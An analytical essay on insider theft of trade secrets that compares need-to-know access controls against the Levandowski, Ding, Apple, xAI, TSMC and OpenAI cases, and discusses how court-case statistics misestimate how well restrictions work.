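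The prosecution's account of his timing supports the higher end. According to Bloomberg Government, Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. In April 2023, for instance, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned him down, saying he hadn't covered many technical points. If he opened documents to answer such questions, he didn't need them for his work at Google. The uploads alone don't prove that he opened them for this purpose, because he may have copied them into his notes much earlier.

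These ranges count categories and can't be converted to percentages of documents, because one category might have contained 40 of the 105 documents and another only three. An engineer who writes GPU software also probably doesn't need every Google design document about it, so a strict need-to-know rule would have withheld some documents even in the category closest to his job.

The rule would also have withheld the wrong documents, from Google's point of view. In February 2023 Ding and Yuan discussed a plan to buy a large number of AI chips, preferably Nvidia's A100 or H100 GPUs, and build a supercomputer. Google's documents about connecting thousands of GPUs were directly relevant to this plan, and they were also the ones Ding's job most clearly required. Need-to-know would probably have withheld the specifications for the inside of a TPU, a chip the plan did not use. Those specifications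 would have been much more useful to a company that designed its own chips.

However, withholding a few categories might have hurt Ding's plans more than their number suggests. His lawyer argued in the opening statement, according to Bloomberg Government, that each document was like one piece of a puzzle. If so, withholding the networking documents would have made the rest less useful too. Steve Novak, a defence expert, went further and testified that nobody could plausibly replicate even parts of Google's system from the 105 documents. If he was right, Google had less to gain from any of these measures than the prosecution's case implied.

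### Four measures compared

A company needs measures to enforce a need-to-know rule. The table estimates how many of the charged items each of four measures would have withheld. It splits folder permissions into two versions because they give opposite results.

| Measure | Levandowski: 26 server files | Levandowski: 7 drive files | Ding: 7 categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folder permissions by subsystem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
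| Folder permissions for regular users only | 26, if someone refused his request | 0 | 0 |
| Document permissions by team | 0 | 0 to 4 | Probably 2 to 5 |
| Access that expires or needs a stated reason | 0, or 26 if someone refused his request | 0 | Probably 0 |
| A limit on bulk copying | Probably 0 | 0 | Probably 0 |

#### Folder permissions in Subversion

Subversion lets an administrator set permissions folder by folder with path rules. Each rule applies to one folder and gives each listed user or group read access, read and write access, or no access. The rule also covers everything inside the folder, except where a subfolder has its own rule.

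Zbrozek, the server's administrator, could have written one rule at the top of the repository that let every hardware engineer read it, and another that restricted projects/Laser to the lidar team. The first rule would have kept the component library open to all the engineers. They could have gone on making full checkouts from habit, because the server leaves out the folders a user can't read and sends the rest. Subversion had offered path rules for years by 2015, so the project would not have needed new software.

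None of this would have stopped Levandowski, the head of lidar, from copying the lidar folder. To keep him out, Zbrozek would have had to limit access to the people who edited the boards and exclude their manager. The server already worked a little like that, because Levandowski had no account at first, but he was given one when he asked. A strict rule would have worked only if someone had refused to let a senior manager see his own team's designs, which is a lot to expect of the engineer who looks after a server.

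Even if Levandowski had been refused access, he might still have obtained the files. The project's engineers had full checkouts on their laptops, and a path rule doesn't control copies that are already off the server. He was recruiting colleagues at the time, and any of them could have given him the lidar folder on a memory card. Waymo's amended complaint alleged that employees who followed him to Otto had downloaded supplier lists and manufacturing details before they left. But asking a colleague for the files would have made that person an accomplice or a witness, a risk he avoided by downloading them himself.

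Path rules would have made no difference to Ding, who took documents from the company intranet.

#### Document permissions by team

Team-based permissions would more likely have limited Ding's theft than Levandowski's. If Google had restricted each document to the team that wrote it and any team whose work depended on it, Ding probably wouldn't have had access to the TPU chip specifications and the SmartNIC chip designs, and perhaps up to three more categories.

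Reducing the number of readers would not have been enough to stop Ding. Suppose Google had restricted a GPU design document from 160,000 people, the number Ding's lawyers gave for many of the documents, to the 500 engineers who worked on GPUs. That would have cut its audience by more than 99%, but Ding would still have had access because he was one of those engineers.

Team permissions also depend on thousands of authors choosing the right setting. Will (2026), in *GSA exposed sensitive information to all agency users on Google Drive*, reported a failure at the General Services Administration, the US agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. Its inspector general found Social Security numbers, information about building security and vendors' proposals in files that every user at the agency could open, including contractors. The agency was using Google's own document software,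 which lets authors restrict a file, but the necessary restrictions were evidently missing from these files. This is one agency's failure, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

Ding's lawyers said Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government. If they were right, Google may have had a similar problem. A company that wants team permissions to work would do better to limit access to the team by default and require authors to take an extra step to share a document more widely.

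Restricting the drive by team would have changed little in Levandowski's case, because he belonged to the lidar team and was one of the leads the tracking document was written for. Only separate permissions within the team, for the people who ran it and the people who calibrated its sensors, would have kept the four practical documents from him.

#### Access that expires or needs a stated reason

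Some companies grant access for a limited time or ask for a reason first. An expiry date would not have hindered Levandowski's use of the server, because he used his account about a week after requesting it. It also could not have recovered the tracking document, which he had already copied to his own MacBook.

Requiring Levandowski to give a reason for access could have stopped him only if the reviewer had been willing to refuse. His manager would have been a better judge of the reason than the server's administrator. Prosecutors wrote that by May 2015 Levandowski had become dissatisfied with his work and role, and a manager who knew that might have wondered why he suddenly wanted every schematic in the project.

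A written reason for the download would at least have been useful afterwards. When Uber's lawyers suggested an innocent explanation, Waymo could have produced the reason Levandowski gave at the time and compared it with what he did next.

Expiring access would have worked poorly against Ding because he pasted text and screenshots from documents into his own notes. If he had lost access to a TPU document when a project ended, he would still have had the version in his notes, so expiry would have protected only documents he had not yet opened.

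Google could also have asked for a reason each time someone opened a sensitive document. Ding could have named his current project for most of what he took, and nobody would have had time to check. The rule would have slowed everyone else down. If the battery company's 1,000 engineers each open 20 documents a day and spend 30 seconds explaining each one, together they lose about 167 hours a day, the full-time work of 21 people. A company would have to limit such a rule to a small number of its most valuable documents. It might have been practical for the specifications of an unreleased chip.

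#### A limit on bulk copying

Levandowski downloaded 14,107 files, and the project's engineers routinely downloaded that many. A daily cap on how much one person can copy would have affected him only if it were set below the size of a full checkout, and a cap that low would have interrupted every new engineer's first day.

If the project had accepted the interruption, it would have needed a cap of about 300 files a day to stop Levandowski from copying everything in the 47 days between the download and his resignation. At that rate, he could have copied the lidar folders in about ten days, if they held a fifth of the files as well as a fifth of the data. Protecting those folders would have required a cap of roughly 60 files a day, which would have made it hard to design circuit boards. Under any of these limits, he could have copied the 26 charged files in a single day.

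A download cap would still have forced Levandowski to return to the server several times, whereas he actually logged in only once. A manager who downloaded exactly the maximum every day for a week would have stood out more than one who made an ordinary full checkout.

If Ding assembled his 1,255 documents over the 18 months that prosecutors described, he averaged a little over three per working day, which is an unremarkable pace. No engineer could do the job under a daily limit that low. Google could instead have prevented readers from copying text out of its most sensitive documents. That would have slowed him down, but he was already taking screenshots, and his files contained 4,374 of them.

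A limit on uploads would have fitted Ding's behaviour better. He sent 129 files to his private account on the first day, and a cap of 20 files a day would have spread those over a week. But he had almost a year, and at that rate he could have uploaded all 1,255 files in about nine weeks. To stop him, Google would have had to block uploads to private accounts altogether, which is data loss prevention rather than a change to what he could read.

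### The costs of segmentation

Zbrozek's complaint about a "chilling effect", reported by Courthouse News, was about lawyers treating ordinary full checkouts as suspicious, not about restricting access. Narrower permissions might have reduced that problem. If engineers can check out only what the project has decided they need, nobody has much reason to question them for doing it.

A separate list of readers for each sensor would also have made it harder for engineers to reuse designs. Three of the charged circuits appear under the same names in the Grizzly Bear, PBr and TBr folders, so the engineers seem to have carried designs over from one sensor to the next. With separate lists, someone starting a new receiver might not have known that a colleague had already built one, and so wouldn't have known to request access to the files. A single list for all of lidar would have avoided most of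 this problem, but it would have left all 26 charged files open to everyone on the team.

Old designs are a harder case. Nobody is building them and a thief can learn from them, which is a reason to restrict access, but the company's own engineers can learn from them too. Waymo wrote in its amended complaint that its experience with "dead-end" designs "continues to inform" its current work. Prosecutors made a similar point about the tracking document, which recorded what the project's engineers had learned from failure as well as success. That knowledge was valuable to both the team and a competitor because it saves people from repeating mistakes. If a company hides its failures from its own engineers, they will repeat some of them.

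According to MLex, Judge Chhabria allowed James Pooley, the defence's expert in Ding's trial, to discuss "the tradeoffs companies have to consider" when they design protections for their secrets. At Google, the main tradeoff is that restricting access makes it harder for engineers to design the chips, machines, networks and software in its AI supercomputers to fit together. An engineer who tunes GPU software but can't read about the network card may spend a week on a problem that one paragraph would have explained.

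If each of 100 engineers on a hardware project lost an hour a week to closed folders and access requests, the restrictions would cost about $500,000 a year at $100 an hour. For sentencing, prosecutors and Levandowski agreed that his theft had caused a loss of between $550,000 and $1.5 million. By that figure, the restrictions would pay for themselves only if they prevented a theft of this size every one to three years. The Uber stake that Waymo received in the settlement was worth about $245 million. If that is closer to the true value of what he took, preventing one such theft would cover the cost of the restrictions for almost 500 years.

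The benefit of segmentation depends on how much of the loss it would have prevented, as well as on the size of the loss. Dividing access by subsystem would have taken engineers' time every week and withheld none of the 26 charged designs from Levandowski. Refusing him an account would have kept him from downloading any of them directly, with almost no disruption, because he had apparently run the lidar team without one. Restrictions are least disruptive when they remove access that people don't use. They can still cause trouble when a manager's job changes or a colleague falls ill, so someone has to be able to grant exceptions quickly and be willing to refuse one to the head of lidar.

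## Do insiders still steal where access is restricted?

Insiders still steal where access is restricted. Apple gave fewer than 4% of its employees access to its secret self-driving car project, and US prosecutors charged three of them with stealing from it. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty, Jizhong Chen pleaded not guilty, and Weibao Wang flew to China before prosecutors charged him. These cases show that restrictions don't stop every theft, but not how many they do stop, because prevented thefts don't lead to prosecutions.

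### Who could read Apple's files

Apple calls employees "disclosed" on a secret project when they are allowed to know about it. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Proudfoot, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement of the case against Zhang, someone already on the project had to sponsor the newcomer and give a business reason, and an administrator then approved or refused the request. Disclosed employees had to request access to the project's databases separately, unless Apple had made them "core employees" of the project.

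| Group | Approximate size | Share of Apple's employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed on the project, 2018 | 5,000 | 3.7% |
| Able to use at least one project database, 2018 | 2,700 | 2% |
| Core employees, January 2019 | 1,200 | 0.9% |

The last figure comes from the complaint against Chen, and reporters interpreted it in two ways that could both be true. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) wrote in *Cracking the Code of Apple's Notorious Secrecy Efforts* that core employees had full access to project information, while Business Insider wrote that they were those who could enter the project's building.

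Apple's rules were much stricter than those for Project Chauffeur's design server, where engineers apparently got an account by emailing the administrator. They also gave access to far fewer people than the 160,000 who, according to Ding's lawyers, could open many of the documents he took. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in its indictment of Wang that Apple granted disclosure on a strict "need to know" basis, but also that Wang had "broad access" to the databases. Proudfoot used the same phrase, "broad access", about Zhang. Apple seems to have applied need-to-know when it decided who could join the project, and much less when it decided what each member could read.

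### Xiaolang Zhang

Zhang designed and tested circuit boards that analysed data from the car's sensors. He was a core employee, so he did not have to request database access. On 30 April 2018, just after paternity leave, he told his supervisor that he was resigning to be near his mother in China. Later in the meeting he said he planned to work for XMotors, a Chinese electric car company. The supervisor thought Zhang was being evasive and called in Apple's security staff, who took his work devices and cut off his access immediately.

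The next day Apple started going through its logs. In one database, Zhang had generated 581 rows of activity on 28 April, compared with 610 in all of the previous month. In another, he had generated 3,390 rows over two days, roughly 300 times his daily rate in the nine months to the end of March, when he generated 1,484 in total.

Zhang admitted moving files to his wife's laptop, where Apple found a folder of about 40 gigabytes. The charge concerned just one file, a 25-page schematic of a circuit board, which only employees disclosed on the project could open. Zhang designed circuit boards for the project, so he could easily have had a good reason to read it. He also downloaded files on the car's battery system and suspension mounts, which are harder to connect with his job. Separate permissions for each team might have kept much of the material from him, but probably not the file that led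 to his conviction. Dividing Project Chauffeur's server by subsystem would have had a similar effect on Levandowski.

Zhang's copying should have been easier to notice than Levandowski's full checkout, which looked like any colleague's. Zhang normally used the databases lightly, but his activity on his last weekend was hundreds of times its usual level. Apple still checked the logs only after he resigned and made his supervisor suspicious.

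FBI agents arrested the former Apple engineer at San Jose airport in July 2018, on his way to China. He pleaded guilty to one count in August 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024).

### Weibao Wang

Neither Levandowski nor Ding is known to have copied a company's main codebase. Wang's alleged theft comes closer to that because, according to the indictment, agents who searched his home found the project's entire source code on his devices.

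Wang worked on the Annotation Team, which developed algorithms to speed up the labelling of real-world objects. One of the six counts against him covers the whole source code. The other five cover software for tracking, for planning the car's behaviour and for planning its motion, plus an architecture design and descriptions of the hardware. An annotation engineer might well use the tracking software, but it is less clear why he would need the motion planner or details of the car's power supply. If the allegations are true, restricting access by team could have kept him from much of what he took. But software engineers sometimes need other teams' code to run and test their own, and a project that allows for this may end up giving everyone access to nearly all of the code.

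In May 2018, Apple reviewed access logs and saw that Wang had opened large amounts of sensitive material in the days before he left on 16 April. Apple was also investigating Zhang that month, which may be why it checked the logs. Wang had accepted a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese company more than four months before he gave notice, and he did not tell Apple where he was going.

In the source code count, prosecutors give a much earlier date, August 2016, only five months after Wang joined. Elsewhere in the indictment, they describe the code found at his home as the version from around the time he left. He may have made a copy in 2016 and updated it later. If the early date is right, Apple did not detect the first copy for about 21 months.

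Agents searched Wang's home on 27 June 2018. He told them he had no plans to travel, then bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou and left that night. A grand jury indicted him in April 2023. The government announced the case the following month, along with four others, according to the South China Morning Post's *US charges ex-Apple engineer Weibao Wang for trying to steal technology*. He can stand trial only if he returns or another country hands him over.

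### Jizhong Chen

Chen joined a hardware design team on the project in June 2018, shortly before agents arrested Zhang. Like every disclosed employee, he had to take in-person secrecy training. About six months after he was hired, a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside the project's secure workspace, according to Caixin Global (2019). Prosecutors said he admitted taking them and backing up some 2,000 files, including manuals and schematics, to a personal hard drive. He had not told Apple that he had applied for a job with a Chinese self-driving car company.

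Photographing a screen avoids download logs, and Apple seems to have prepared for this. Business Insider reports that investigators found more than 100 photographs of Chen's screen, and that his name appeared in them because Apple's system displayed it there. But the name could identify him only after someone had the photographs, and the colleague was the one who exposed him.

Chen's files came from a backup of his own work computer, and two of the photographs showed a diagram of the car's sensors and a bundle of wiring. All of this sounds close to an electrical engineer's job. Narrower permissions would have protected Apple only if he had saved documents he didn't need to that computer, and the published accounts of the complaint do not suggest that he did. The case was still pending in early 2024, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade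 Secrets*.

No one accused any of the three men of using a colleague's account.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

The AI company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. According to xAI's complaint, Li was one of the company's first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train its chatbot Grok. The complaint describes his access as "restricted and controlled", but also says he had access to and responsibility for components across all of xAI's technology. Both descriptions could be accurate at a company that small. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, xAI said in its later suit against OpenAI that it limited Grok's model code and its data centre specifications to a small group of engineers and executives. Li was presumably in that group.

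xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system, after renaming and compressing them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. Google relied on a similar promise from Ding.

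The company says it discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. If so, it found the copying after 17 days, compared with about ten months for Levandowski's download, but still too late to stop Li from leaving with the files. The software evidently recorded the upload without blocking it.

xAI says Li admitted the theft in two meetings and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. That would be strong evidence, but the description comes from the company suing him.

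In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin permanently dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that Lin wrote that xAI had presented "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking about past projects, as attempts to obtain secrets. She ruled on OpenAI's behaviour and did not decide whether Li took the files.

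If xAI's account is right, need-to-know restrictions would have kept very little from Li, because his job covered nearly everything. He was in much the same position as Maria, the battery company's engineer who has to read every file.

### Getting past one's own permissions

Restrictions can only push thieves towards other methods if other methods exist, and two recent cases suggest what they look like.

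One case concerns TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted three people over information about TSMC's 2-nanometre manufacturing process, then its newest. They alleged that a former TSMC engineer, who had moved to the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, repeatedly asked engineers still at TSMC for confidential material. He allegedly wanted it to improve Tokyo Electron's machines so that TSMC would buy them for the new process. TSMC said it had noticed unauthorised activity during routine monitoring.

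The former engineer no longer had access of his own, so TSMC could not have restricted it further. He allegedly relied on other people's access and took the risk that one of them would report him. Levandowski might have had to do the same if Google had refused him an account.

In the other case, FBI agents arrested OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026 for allegedly trying to record conversations rather than take files. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. This is not a trade secret charge. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and prosecutors say Alfozan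 was not authorized to enter the room or join meetings there.

Prosecutors also say he had used a workplace tool to look up the company's meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. If that is true, he could find out a good deal about where people held the meetings he couldn't attend. Companies rarely treat room calendars as sensitive, and restricting them would inconvenience employees, but here they may have helped him get around a much more important restriction.

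In November, prosecutors added that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). He may have been able to open those files with his own account. A court has ordered him to stay in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*), and he is presumed innocent.

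### How often thieves had permission

The best-known statistics on insider theft come from the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has collected hundreds of cases of insider crime. Its researchers record the same details for each case, using court records, news reports and interviews. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Moore and colleagues analysed 48 cases and described two common patterns. An "entitled independent" acts alone and takes work he helped to produce, often because he feels it is partly his. An "ambitious leader" recruits other insiders, partly because he wants more than he can take by himself. The TSMC allegations resemble the second pattern.

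Eric Shaw, who co-wrote that paper, and Harley Stock reviewed the research on such thefts for the security company Symantec the same year. In *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, they reported that 75% of the thieves had taken material they were authorised to access.

Better restrictions could prevent more than the other 25%, because a company can authorise more access than a job requires, as Google probably did for Ding. The figure is also old, and it comes from even older cases. Many of the thieves worked before companies kept most of their documents on searchable internal websites, a change that may have made wide permissions more common.

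In six of the eight cases here, counting the two Google cases, the person used permissions the company had given him, or is accused of doing so. That is also 75%, but the match is a coincidence. These cases are included because court filings describe the person's access in unusual detail, so they are useful to study but can't be used to estimate how often insiders steal this way.

### The thefts that never reach court

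The CERT collection has a less obvious version of the same problem, because it can include only thefts that somebody discovered and made public. It leaves out people who gave up when they couldn't open a folder, people who stole without anyone noticing, and thefts that companies dealt with quietly by firing someone or accepting a signed promise.

Let *a* be the number of would-be thieves who want files they can already open, and *u* the number who want files they can't. Restrictions stop a share *s* of the second group. Of the thefts that go ahead, a share *p* of those by the first group reaches court, and a share *q* of those by the second. The share of court cases in which the thief had permission is then

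a·p / (a·p + u·(1 − s)·q)

Researchers can observe this result, but to find out how well restrictions work they need *s*, and the other four numbers are unknown too.

Suppose 100 engineers at companies like the battery company decide to steal files. Sixty want files they have permission to open, and 40 want files they don't. Access restrictions stop 30 of the 40, and the other 10 get around them. If a fifth of the 60 thefts and two-fifths of the 10 reach court, there are 12 cases in which the engineer had permission to open the files and 4 in which the engineer didn't.

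Now suppose that restrictions stop nobody, but only a tenth of the second group's thefts reach court, perhaps because a thief who uses a colleague's login leaves the colleague's name in the logs. The first group again produces 12 cases, and the second group's 40 thefts produce 4. The court record is the same in both situations, with the thief having permission in 75% of cases, although restrictions prevented 30 thefts in the first situation and none in the second.

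At a company with no restrictions, the figure would be 100%, because everyone who stole from it would have had permission. A high figure can therefore mean either that restrictions work well or that they barely exist.

Court cases probably also overrepresent people who left for competitors, because a departure can prompt a company to check for theft. Apple checked Zhang's logs only after he resigned, and Wang's activity was discovered only after he had left. An engineer who copies files and stays for another ten years may never be reviewed.

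Apple's three cases also don't show whether restricting access prevented theft. All three men were among the 5,000 people on the car project, not the 130,000 or more outside it. The restrictions may have stopped some of those outsiders, or none of them may have wanted to steal car designs.

Companies could find out more than researchers can. Apple uses its disclosure tool to manage every request to join a project and to record everyone admitted. If Apple also keeps a record of refusals, it could check whether people it turned down later tried to get the same material another way or left for a competitor in that field. Most of them would be innocent, and a few suspicious cases would not prove that anyone had planned a theft. A company could run a better test by tightening permissions for some teams before others and comparing the amount of unusual copying in each team's logs. But thefts are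 rare enough that even a company of Apple's size might wait years for a clear answer.
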